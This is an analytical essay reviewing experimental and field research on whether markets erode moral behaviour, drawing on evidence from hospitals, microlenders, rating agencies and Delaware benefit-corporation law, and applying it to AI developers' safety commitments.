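Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Of their 666 participants in Zurich, 604 took part in an experiment with up to 20 Swiss francs at stake. Taking the money cancelled a donation of 60 francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The other 62 participants only judged whether taking the money was acceptable, and 61 of them expected most people to call it inappropriate.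 The table shows the share of participants who would take 10 francs or less, counting those who played ten rounds if they would do so at least once.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one, as Falk and Szech did, closely reproduces their result. But repetition accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two figures. The market made no difference in a single round and no statistically significant difference over ten.

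Participants' choices did not become steadily less moral over the rounds. About 60% of those who made ten decisions alone changed their price at least once. Judged by their most moral choice, 42.1% of these people would take 10 francs or less, similar to the share among people who decided only once, but this rises to 89.5% when they are judged by their least moral choice. Part of the effect of repetition therefore comes from counting people by their worst round, but a weaker effect remains when the researchers use each person's median price.

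A person's worst round may be a suitable measure for catastrophic risk, though it is unfair for most purposes. A frontier developer decides every few months whether a new model is safe enough, and one careless decision could cause a catastrophe. Someone who gives way at random one time in ten has about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten decisions. On this evidence, the pace of releases may threaten a company's standards more than the presence of competitors does.

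### "If I don't, someone else will"

A trader who refused to trade in the mouse experiment could usually save a mouse, but in many real markets someone else would make the sale. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) tested whether this difference matters. Five buyers and five sellers traded units, each of which cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Early units were profitable, but later ones left the buyer and seller as little as €0.20 to share.

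When each person could trade only one unit, 16% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing but did comparatively large harm. When anyone could supply or buy the whole market's 15 units, so that refusing to trade would not reduce the total, 83% tried to make such trades. Trading then looked just as it would if nobody cared about the vaccines. When each person could trade up to three units but could not take over anyone else's share, only 32% attempted these trades, so the number of units was not the main cause of the increase.

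Ziegler and colleagues then looked for the reason. Participants considered the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they held the same principles but followed them to different degrees. The result was the same in groups whose members had all shown middling concern for the charity, so it did not depend on a few ruthless traders capturing the market. The researchers also told some groups that many traders had been active in an earlier session and others that few had. Those who expected more activity traded more themselves.

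This experiment is closely relevant to Anthropic, which also argues that others will go ahead if it does not. That belief was largely true in the laboratory, where other traders did step in. But a safety-focused firm should worry about how completely the belief removed restraint, even among people who disapproved of what they were doing. Even a clear leader may find the excuse convincing, though its pause would do the most to delay the danger.

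A clear social norm might limit use of the excuse. In the 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to use it where there was no norm. In the published version (2023), they more cautiously describe the data only as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. The participants in the vaccine experiment had such a norm and mostly ignored it, and AI developers do not even agree on when releasing a frontier model would be wrong.

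### When a harmless product is for sale

In these experiments, people could avoid causing harm only by refusing to trade. A safety-focused company claims to offer an alternative, a more careful product that customers will choose even if it costs more to make. Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a market in which firms could offer such an alternative. Six firms sold to five consumers for 24 rounds, and each product was worth 50 to its buyer. One kind cost nothing to make but took 60 from a bystander, while the other cost 10 to make and harmed nobody.

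About 45% of the products sold were harmless, and this share held steady over time, whereas firms would have sold only harmful products if everyone cared only about money. Harmless products sold at higher prices, but the difference covered only part of their extra cost, so firms and consumers shared that cost. Adding firms lowered prices but slightly increased the share of harmless products. This result is roughly what Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts for firms that can adjust their prices, and it is the best experimental support for the idea of a race to the top.

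People who faced the same choices outside a market chose the harmless option slightly more often. Ziegler and colleagues put the gap in Switzerland at 14 percentage points and note that it is not statistically significant in every analysis. In a parallel study in China, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2014) found more harmful production than in the Swiss markets and a much wider gap between behaviour inside and outside the market. In the published paper, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) still describe responsible behaviour in the Swiss markets as generally robust.

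Consumers in these markets could see which products did harm, or could find out at little or no cost. Customers of AI companies can seldom do either, and they may care less about catastrophic risks than the Swiss students cared about a bystander in the same room.

### Forty-five designs for one question

Because results are this sensitive to the details, any single experiment is a poor guide. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured the extent of this problem. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, randomly chose 50 of the 95 submissions, and ran the 45 that the teams completed. In January 2022, they randomly assigned 18,123 participants, each to one of the designs, with or without competition.

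Twenty-three designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the rest measured donations or generosity. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and the competitive version paid them a bonus for reporting more than a rival, which gave them a reason to lie. In another, groups of 25 competed for £10 at a tedious task, and the researchers then measured how much of a separate 50p each person gave to charity.

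On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was a Cohen's *d* of −0.086, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive group behaves worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

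The results varied across designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues calculate that someone who ran just one of the designs should expect a result between −0.477 and 0.308. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Whether cheating could help someone win, or whether the winner received money, explained little of this variation. The half of the designs that other teams rated most highly gave no clear evidence of an effect in either direction. Four designs in which the two groups dropped out at different rates may have exaggerated the average, which falls to −0.066 without them.

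This average is more trustworthy than one drawn from published studies because the teams registered their plans in advance and Huber and colleagues reported every result. It gives little support to the claim that competition by itself corrupts people. It does not show what happens when competition persists for years, or when a company could lose its place in the market by being careful.

### The licence of a good cause

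A company that thinks of itself as the responsible one also risks what psychologists call moral licensing. People who have done something good, or feel they have, may allow themselves to behave worse afterwards. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir mention moral licensing as a possible reason why their participants' standards varied from round to round.

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, looked for moral licensing among employees. They hired more than 1,500 online workers who did not know they were in an experiment. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, the workers transcribed images and received part of their pay in advance, so they could take the money and do nothing, or pretend that the images were unreadable. Some learned that the company would give money to a UNICEF education programme. When the employer did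 good works of this kind, 24% more workers shirked. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in 100 would have shirked anyway, about 25 did.

In List and Momeni's 2017 working paper, which covered more than 3,000 workers, the number of cheaters rose by 20% when the company donated to charity. Cheating was most common when the company described the donation as made on the workers' behalf. The number of cheaters then rose by 30%, which fits the idea that workers felt they had earned moral credit. In a further experiment, the company moved part of the workers' wages to charity. Cheating rose by 25% when it moved 5% of wages and by 53% when it moved 29%, though resentment over lower pay may explain some of the increase.

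Anthropic's employees hear that their work helps the world survive a dangerous technology, which is a much bigger reason to feel virtuous than a donation to UNICEF. If moral licensing works the same way at Anthropic, staff might examine a risky decision less closely because they trust their own motives. But List and Momeni's workers were cheating their employer on a dull task, not choosing between the company's success and the public's safety. The experiment also does not show that a company with a mission treats outsiders worse than one without.

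Other research suggests that licensing depends on why people do good. Chicago Booth describes studies in China and the United States by Sam Yam and three colleagues, in which helping at work made employees feel entitled to misbehave only if they had helped because of outside pressure. If that pattern holds, people who joined a company out of concern about AI would be less prone to licensing. Talking about responsibility may even improve conduct. Economists at Zurich found that people who took part in public discussion of social responsibility later behaved more responsibly in a market, whatever their norms and values (University of Zurich, *Public Discourse Promotes Socially Responsible Behavior*, 2024).

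### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview about the power of the courts. Some students read that the speaker was a criminal, and others that he was a respected official. The criminal changed almost nobody's mind when he argued for more lenient courts. When he argued for stricter courts, which could only hurt him, he was about as persuasive as the official.

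Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained this kind of result in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Listeners expect a speaker to take a certain position and look for a reason when he takes a different one. If his interests and background cannot explain it, the facts seem the most likely reason. In their experiment, a speaker who argued for protecting the environment was more persuasive when listeners had expected him to side with business.

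The three psychologists distinguished two reasons for expecting a biased message. A speaker with a knowledge bias has seen mainly one side of a question because of his background, so he may be sincere but wrong. A speaker with a reporting bias says what suits his audience or situation, whatever he believes. Critics accuse Anthropic of both. Those who think it recruited people already convinced of the danger are alleging a knowledge bias, while David Sacks alleges a reporting bias when he accuses it of regulatory capture. A company could answer the second charge, but not the first, by giving up something valuable.

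These findings imply that a market leader's warning could persuade people who think restraint would hurt the company but not people who think restraint would help it. A warning from a company that sells AI is also surprising the first time, but after several years listeners come to expect warnings from that company. By the same reasoning, a warning would now be more persuasive from a developer known for dismissing the danger.

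These two experiments offer limited evidence because people judged a message from a stranger with whom they had no history. To test the point for AI, researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same warning from a leading developer, a trailing one or a university, and separately vary whether readers learn that the speaker would profit from the rules it proposes. If researchers varied only the speaker's name, they couldn't distinguish people who distrust AI companies in general from people who had noticed a conflict of interest.

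### From the laboratory to a large company

The most obvious difference is in the stakes. A participant in Bonn could gain at most €20, a trivial sum beside the value of Anthropic employees' shares. Larger rewards should make temptation stronger, but the possible harm is also larger, and would fall on the decision-makers as well as on strangers. The harm is also far less certain. Participants knew that a mouse would die or that a charity would lose a donation, whereas nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ziegler and colleagues cite work by Christine Exley showing that people use doubt about a charity's impact as an excuse not to give, and any AI developer could use doubt about catastrophe in the same way.

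Experimenters assign people to groups at random, whereas companies and their employees choose each other. In *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements*, Burbano (2016) found that online workers asked for less pay after learning that an employer was socially responsible. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry business. Interest rose by 26% when they told applicants that the work would help underprivileged children, nearly as much as when they offered $15 an hour instead of $11. The people attracted by this message also worked faster and for longer.

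A reputation for responsibility therefore helps a firm hire, which gives a safety-focused firm a selfish reason to protect it. But that reputation may be fragile. Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier found that workers were less impressed by a company's donation if it had followed market research showing that giving was good for business. Success can also change who applies. A company whose shares have made its early staff rich will attract some people who would never have joined for the mission alone.

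Bartling and Weber designed their market so that firms could not build a reputation between rounds, so participants behaved well without hope of future reward. Real companies have reputations to protect, so they may behave better than firms did in the laboratory. But repeated decisions also give a company more occasions to lapse, as they did in Zurich.

Hardly any of these experiments resemble how a company makes decisions. A release passes through researchers, executives and sometimes a board, and each of them may assume that someone else will object if there is a serious problem. Ziegler and colleagues cite a study of committees by Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech, who found that members act more selfishly when they think their own vote will not change the outcome. Giving several people a veto should help, because any one of them can stop a bad decision, but nearly half of the mice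 in the mouse experiment died even though both traders had a veto.

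## Hospitals, microlenders and rating agencies: what competition did to their missions

Hospitals, lenders and inspection stations have faced commercial pressure for decades, and researchers have records of thousands of them. Unlike volunteers in a laboratory, these organisations can lose customers permanently. But they were not randomly assigned to their markets, so researchers may attribute to competition an effect that some feature of the town or industry caused.

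The studies address how more competition affects an organisation's public purpose and what an organisation does with market power, meaning the ability to charge well above cost without losing many customers. These are separate questions, because competition might force a hospital to neglect its mission, while a hospital with no competitors might neglect it by choice. Anthropic's strategy depends on favourable answers to both, since the company has to keep its standards while it competes and then use its position to promote safety.

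### Nonprofit hospitals with profit-seeking neighbours

In many American cities, nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals compete for the same patients. Nonprofits make up nearly two-thirds of general hospitals in metropolitan areas. They may earn a surplus but cannot distribute it to owners. It is difficult, and sometimes illegal, for any hospital to turn away patients who pay badly, but managers can decide which services to open or close.

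Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, examined 45 medical services at non-rural general hospitals in the US from 1988 to 2005. They compared nonprofits in markets where for-profit hospitals had a share above 15% with nonprofits in markets where that share was below 10%. The first group was 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery and 5.8 points more likely to offer magnetic resonance imaging, both profitable services. It was 5.9 points less likely to offer HIV/AIDS treatment and 6.0 points less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care, which usually lose money. Burn care was the only unprofitable service that didn't fit this pattern, and the difference was statistically insignificant.

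A hospital can change in this way without caring any less about its patients. Suppose a nonprofit earns $10 million a year from heart surgery, which covers losses of $6 million on psychiatric emergencies and $4 million on HIV care. A for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes half of the heart patients. The nonprofit now has $5 million to cover $10 million in losses, so it must close the psychiatric unit or find another source of income. Horwitz and Nichols favour this kind of explanation, in which at least some nonprofits provide as much care as they can afford. If nonprofits had instead been trying to meet the needs of the whole community, they would have offered more of the services that their for-profit neighbours neglected.

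The main threat to this inference is that for-profit hospitals choose where to operate. They may prefer places with well-insured patients, where any hospital would offer more heart surgery. Horwitz and Nichols used detailed controls for local incomes, ages, education and employment, and got similar results when they classified each hospital by its market in the first year of the data. When they relied on changes within a metropolitan area over time, most results were in the same direction, but few were statistically significant. For-profit shares changed so little within each area that this test may have been too weak to find an effect.

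Competition also leaves much of the difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in place. In *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011), Horwitz and Nichols found the same effect of for-profit neighbours in rural areas. But rural nonprofits were still more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and they responded less to changes in a service's profitability.

Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, had a firmer basis for a causal claim because he observed how hospitals reacted to a change in their incentives. California had begun to pay hospitals more for treating many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor. Nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded significantly more than other nonprofits. Differences in their finances did not explain the gap, which Duggan attributes to stiffer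 competition in those areas. The make-up of the nonprofits' boards was also consistent with the idea that for-profit neighbours had made them more commercial.

Here the more commercial hospitals did more for poor patients, because California had made it profitable. Competition seems to have made nonprofits respond faster to financial incentives, whether or not those incentives served their mission. If AI developers behave similarly, those under the most commercial pressure will be the first to neglect unrewarded precautions and also the first to respond when a government rewards caution.

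### What nonprofit hospitals do with market power

In these data, the closest equivalent to a mission-driven firm that has won its market is a nonprofit hospital with no serious rivals. It can charge insurers more, and no competitor is taking its profitable patients. Sunita Desai and Kyle Smith explain in Equitable Growth's *The impacts of increasing U.S. hospital consolidation on Medicaid recipients* that American authorities have historically approved nonprofit mergers because they believed the hospitals would not raise prices, or would spend any extra profit on poorer patients. The argument for letting a safety-focused company lead the AI market has the same form.

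The belief about prices was wrong. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, Simpson and Shin found that nonprofit hospitals charged more when their county had fewer competing hospitals or their nearest competitor was further away. In *Competition Among Hospitals*, Gaynor and Vogt (2003) simulated a merger of two Californian hospital chains. The simulated merger barely changed prices in Los Angeles but raised them by up to 58% in San Luis Obispo County, where it created a near monopoly. The predicted rise would have been nearly as large if the chains had been nonprofits.

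Higher prices could still serve the mission if hospitals spent the proceeds on it. Capps, Carlton and David (2020), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, tested this with detailed data from California. They found no evidence that nonprofits that gained market power increased their charity care or unprofitable services by more than for-profits that gained it. The finding concerns changes in care, so nonprofits could still provide more charity care than for-profits at every level of market power. The hospitals may also have spent the money on something the study did not count, such as better equipment or research, but regulators had been told to expect charity care and unprofitable services.

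Desai and Smith's own research suggests that market power can even reduce a nonprofit's service to the poor. With colleagues at New York University, they studied 192 hospitals in New York State from 2006 to 2012, 17 of which changed hands in that period. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each hospital's percentage share of the market. A market with four equal hospitals scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. When mergers raised the index by 1%, births to Medicaid patients fell by 2.2% at nonprofit hospitals and rose by 9.8% at public ones. By their rough calculation, nonprofits admitted 1,977 fewer such patients a year, and public hospitals took in 1,580 of them, or 80%.

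A likely reason for the shift is that market power let the nonprofits charge private insurers more, so they lost more revenue on each bed they gave to a Medicaid patient. New York restricts for-profit hospitals and the study included none, so the nonprofits were not copying for-profit neighbours. The study cannot show that the hospitals intended the shift. Fewer of the doctors who treated many Medicaid patients sent them to hospitals in concentrated markets, but Equitable Growth notes that the doctors may have decided this themselves. Merging hospitals may also have differed from others in ways the data do not capture.

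National figures show a similar pattern as profits grew, though they include nonprofits with little market power. Derek Jenkins and Vivian Ho found that the average nonprofit hospital's annual operating profit rose from $43 million in 2012 to $58.6 million in 2019, while its cash reserves rose from $133.3 million to $224.3 million (Rice University, *Nonprofit hospitals use proceeds to boost cash reserves*, 2023). Healthcare Dive reported that charity care fell from $6.7 million to $6.4 million. That was equivalent to about 16% of operating profit in 2012 and 11% in 2019.

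The American Hospital Association, which represents the industry, objects that such comparisons exaggerate profits and ignore the Affordable Care Act, which extended insurance to millions of people and so left fewer in need of charity. The second point is a good one, but hospitals could have spent the savings from giving away less care on their communities in other ways. *Association of State Medicaid Expansion With Hospital Community Benefit Spending* found that the extra revenue did not lead to more direct community spending, even though large and urban hospitals had gained the most.

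### Microlenders and the Compartamos offering

Microfinance is making small loans to poor people without collateral. Muhammad Yunus and his Grameen Bank in Bangladesh made it famous and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006. From the 1980s, donors urged microlenders to become profitable, arguing that subsidies would never cover everyone who needed a loan. Critics predicted mission drift, because a large loan costs little more to administer than a small one, so a lender seeking profit has reason to move towards better-off customers.

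*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) examined rating agencies' data on 379 microlenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008 and found no mission drift in the industry as a whole. The average loan, under $750 adjusted for local prices, was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although incomes per head in developing countries had nearly doubled. Group lending and rural lending, which tend to reach poorer people, had both increased. Only the lenders' preference for women borrowers had weakened.

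A stable average loan size can hide drift at individual lenders if new ones with smaller loans keep joining the sample. Mersland and Strøm therefore compared lenders by age and found that older ones did not make larger loans. Their sample may still be unusual because it consists of rated lenders, and lenders seek a rating mainly to attract outside funding. Loan size is also only a rough guide to the borrower's poverty.

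Mersland and Strøm did find drift in the relationship between profit and loan size. Lenders with higher profits or higher costs per customer made larger loans. Their model is close to arithmetic. Leaving aside deposits and risk, the average loan must equal the sum of profit and cost per customer, divided by the lender's interest margin. A lender with a margin of 20%, costs of $60 and a profit of $20 per customer needs an average loan of $400. To earn a profit of $40, it must either raise the average loan to $500 or cut its costs to $40. Mersland and Strøm found that costs mattered more than profits, so an efficient lender could seek profit and keep its poor customers. Because larger loans also raise profit per customer, they used statistical techniques to isolate the effect of profit on loan size, and their conclusion depends on how well those techniques worked.

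Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2009), in *Microfinance Meets the Market*, are more doubtful about commercial lending. They studied 346 lenders with nearly 18 million borrowers and found that nonprofits generally served poorer households than for-profits did. Commercial microfinance banks made loans about four times as large, on average, as those of nongovernmental organisations, and a smaller share of their customers were women. The study compared lenders at one point in time, so the banks may have served better-off people from the start. In *Financial Performance and Outreach*, an earlier study of 124 lenders, they found that a lender could serve the poor at a profit, but that profit conflicted with serving the very poorest.

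None of these studies measures competition directly. In theory, competition could harm the poorest borrowers, as it harmed psychiatric patients, by reducing the profits that a lender with no rivals can earn from its better customers and use to subsidise the others. Mersland and Strøm cite a 2005 model by Craig McIntosh and Bruce Wydick with this result, but object that it assumes a fixed number of customers, whereas the number of borrowers in their own data grew by 44% a year. The AI market is also growing fast, which should ease the pressure on each company while the growth lasts.

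The most famous dispute about mission drift in microfinance concerned Compartamos, which began lending to poor Mexican women in 1990, became a commercial bank in 2006 and sold shares to the public in April 2007. According to Cull and colleagues, the existing owners sold 30% of their holdings, investors asked for 13 times as many shares as were on offer, and the bank was soon worth $1.6 billion. Each of the two founders made tens of millions of dollars on paper. Borrowers were paying interest of 94% a year, including tax.

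Yunus said he was shocked and predicted a backlash against microfinance. He thought Compartamos had become the kind of moneylender that Grameen existed to replace. Compartamos's supporters replied that profit had let it grow from 60,000 customers in 2000 to more than 800,000, most of whom would otherwise have had worse options. They hoped private investors would now put $30 billion a year into microfinance, up from $4 billion.

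Each side was partly right. Nearly a quarter of the bank's interest revenue in 2005 was profit. Borrowers paid about 82% in 2007, excluding tax. If the profit share was still the same, a lender with the same costs and no profit would have had to charge roughly 60%, so most of the price covered the cost of making tiny loans. But the supporters' argument justified only as much profit as growth required. Richard Rosenberg, who studied the offering for a consortium of donors, concluded that Compartamos could have charged much less and grown only somewhat more slowly. The owners' sale of their existing shares did not pay for any loans, so its benefit to the poor depended on whether it drew other investors into microlending.

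Later evidence on the loans' effects disappointed both camps. By then Compartamos had more than two million borrowers, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Microcredit for Women in Mexico*. Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman randomly chose which communities the bank would expand into, and reported in *Microcredit Impacts* (2015) that the loans didn't transform borrowers' lives or do them much visible harm.

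The backlash that Yunus predicted came in India. The microlender SKS listed its shares there in August 2010, and within months the state of Andhra Pradesh imposed severe restrictions on the whole industry after reports of suicides among indebted borrowers. Many lenders that had never sold shares to the public also suffered. A company that grows rich in the name of a cause can damage the credibility of others in that cause as well as its own.

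### When the customer wants leniency

Some businesses sell judgements that the public relies on, and their mission is to be accurate. In New York State, private garages test whether vehicles meet emissions limits. The driver pays for the test and wants a pass, but other people breathe the exhaust too. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles more often, and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed.

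The main threat to this inference is that places with many garages might simply have cleaner cars. It is harder to explain in this way why garages lose customers whose cars they fail, and this loss shows how competition presses garages to be lenient. In the economic models, reputation keeps a seller honest, but here a garage benefits from being known as lenient. The four researchers expected this especially where firms cannot compete on price, as in New York, where the state controls the fee. Dewatripont and Tirole's model also predicts that firms with fixed prices will compete by lowering their standards.

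Credit rating agencies are in a similar position because the companies that issue bonds usually pay to have them rated. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor from the late 1990s. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, by between a tenth and a half of a step on their scale for a typical increase in Fitch's share. Their ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. This second result matters more, since higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer.

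Fitch did not choose its industries at random, however. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Entry has even raised standards in the market for insurance ratings, which one older agency had dominated. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips showed in 2012 that when S&P entered, it demanded more of an insurer than that agency did for a similar rating. A newcomer with a reputation to protect could attract strong insurers that wanted to distinguish themselves from weak ones.

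The effect of competition also depends on who pays the new competitor. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to companies' credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began to rate the same companies. Investors want to know about trouble early, and Egan-Jones exposed S&P's mistakes by telling them.

### Where competition improved conduct

Two studies of ordinary companies found that competition went with more responsible behaviour. One of them, *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue* (2010) by Daniel Fernández-Kranz and Juan Santaló, reported that American companies in less concentrated industries had better social ratings, and that ratings improved when imports increased. Companies in competitive industries also polluted less, which is harder to fake than a social rating that may partly reward good publicity.

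Caroline Flammer's *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015) has the stronger design. She used large cuts in American import tariffs between 1992 and 2005, which exposed some manufacturers to foreign competition and left others protected. The exposed companies increased their social responsibility efforts relative to the others. Flammer attributes this to companies trying to stand out in another way because they could not beat foreign rivals on price. Tariffs may have fallen for reasons related to an industry's prospects, but it is unclear why that would make its companies more responsible.

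Fernández-Kranz and Santaló also found that social ratings varied more among companies in competitive industries, as one would expect if some firms courted customers who care about responsibility while others ignored them. This is encouraging for a company that wants to sell a safer product, but it gives less support to the idea of a race to the top. If the danger comes from the least careful developer, a wider spread of standards could put everyone in more danger even as the average improves.

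Health care offers more direct but mixed evidence on whether good conduct spreads. David Grabowski and Richard Hirth found in *Competitive Spillovers Across Non-profit and For-profit Nursing Homes* that for-profit homes provided better care where nonprofits had more of the market. But Jan Clement and colleagues, whose work Horwitz and Nichols describe, found that for-profit hospitals in mixed markets gave less charity care as nonprofits gave more. A for-profit home has to match better nursing because it attracts residents, while a for-profit hospital would rather leave charity care to others because it attracts patients who cannot pay.

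### Who pays, and what they can see

Much of the disagreement among these studies disappears once one asks whether the person who pays wants the good conduct and can recognise it.

| Market | Who pays | What the payer wants | What happened with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The driver | A pass | Garages passed more vehicles |
| Credit ratings, issuer pays | The company rated | A high rating | Higher and less accurate ratings, though the cause is disputed |
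| Credit ratings, investor pays the entrant | The investor | An accurate rating | The older agency's ratings improved |
| Nonprofit hospitals | Insurers and public programmes | Care for their own members | More profitable services, fewer unprofitable ones |
| Manufactured goods | Consumers and businesses | A good price, and sometimes a responsible supplier | Better social ratings and less pollution |

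AI models belong in more than one row of the table. Customers want a model that does not invent facts, leak their data or delete their files, and they soon notice when it does, so competition should push developers towards safety on these matters, much as it did in nursing homes. But customers can seldom see precautions against catastrophe, and may even prefer a model without them, so here the market for AI models most resembles emissions testing.

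The comparison between garages and AI developers is imperfect. Drivers go to a garage only to get their cars through inspection, whereas hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because its developer is careless about catastrophic risks. AI companies can also lower their prices to make up for an unpopular safeguard, though this doesn't work for people who already use a chatbot for free. A developer that wants to keep those users may face the same pressure to be lenient as a garage with a fixed fee. On the other hand, competition encouraged leniency in New York even though it was illegal, and many of the precautions AI developers take are not required by law.

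Outside evaluation would help only if the evaluators did not depend on the developers they judge. A developer that can choose which evaluator to pay is in the same position as a company shopping for a credit rating. Insurers or large customers could pay instead, which would be closer to Egan-Jones's model.

Hospitals are the better guide to the effects of market power, and their record gives little reason to hope that a mission-driven leader will spend its advantage on the mission. Nonprofit hospitals should have found this easier than an AI company would, because they cannot pay dividends, and a hospital with no rival for fifty miles can be somewhat generous without losing its position. Anthropic has shareholders and close competitors, so it could lose both money and its lead by exercising the restraint it recommends. However, its founders have more personal control than most hospital managers,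 and they may care more about catastrophe than a typical hospital board cares about charity. The hospital studies describe averages, so Anthropic could be an exception, but outsiders would need evidence from its own conduct to believe that it is.

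## Benefit corporations: what the law requires and how such companies have behaved

A public benefit corporation is less constrained than a nonprofit hospital because it can pay dividends and sell shares like any other company. Anthropic has been one since 2021, and OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025. Both chose the Delaware version, so Delaware law sets the obligations that come with this status.

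### What Delaware law requires

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013. To become one, a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect may be artistic, religious, scientific or technological, among other things, so almost any business can name one that qualifies.

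Directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get, so a board may favour profit in every close case and still say that it has balanced all three.

The law also makes a director's choice very hard to challenge. A balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict of interest, so a founder with shares worth billions can still be "disinterested" when deciding whether to delay a product. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the required interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. A company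 can therefore excuse that director from paying damages, because Delaware allows this for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The people the company is supposed to benefit have no such right, even if the charter names them. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. Going public therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic over this duty. At the closing price on its first day of trading, 2% of the company was worth about $35 billion, while $2 million bought about 20,600 shares.

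Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, expect few such lawsuits. Large shareholders are mostly institutions with duties to their own investors, and they are unlikely to sue to make a company spend more on its social purpose. If they won, they would get a court order but no damages. The argument is weaker for Anthropic, where many employees probably own enough stock to sue and some joined because of the mission. But those employees would still have to show that no sensible person could have approved the board's decision.

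At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring them. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

Delaware has made it easier to drop public benefit corporation (PBC) status. Until 2020, doing so took the votes of two-thirds of the shares. A company now needs only its board's approval and a simple majority of outstanding shares to adopt or abandon the form. The original act also gave shareholders appraisal rights when their company became a PBC, so those who objected could have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. The current statute no longer contains that provision. These changes made the form more attractive to large listed companies but less useful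 as a promise, since Fisch and Davidoff Solomon point out that a bare majority can now abandon a purpose on which employees, customers and other shareholders had relied.

Most of these rules are defaults, and Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, argues that they undermine the form's value as a commitment. A company could bind itself more tightly by writing stricter terms into its charter. For example, the charter could require annual public reports with outside certification, treat a failure to balance interests as a breach of the duty of loyalty, or require a larger majority to drop benefit corporation status.

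Suppose a public benefit corporation has finished an AI model that would earn $10 billion if released now, but its researchers want six more months of testing. The law would protect the directors whether they waited or read the researchers' memo and released the model anyway. A company that believes its market leadership makes AI safer could even describe the early release as serving the public benefit.

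### B Lab's certificate

A PBC is easy to confuse with a "B Corp", which is a company certified by the private nonprofit B Lab. B Lab also drafted the model benefit corporation law and urged states to adopt it. *The Impact of B Corp Certification on Growth* (Paelman, Van Cauwenberge and Vander Bauwhede, 2021) describes how certification works. A company assesses its own governance and its treatment of workers, customers and the environment, and must score at least 80 out of 200. B Lab audits the score. The company then pays an annual fee, promises to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions, amends its charter accordingly, and repeats the process every three years.

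More than 9,000 companies hold B Corp certification, according to Smith School of Business' *Does B Corp Certification Motivate Customers*. A PBC does not need to be certified, and a company that loses its certification keeps its legal form. *Durability of the B Corp Certification* followed 7,598 companies certified by the end of 2022 and found that 1,849 of them, about 24%, later lost or gave up their certification. Most of those 1,849 were still in business.

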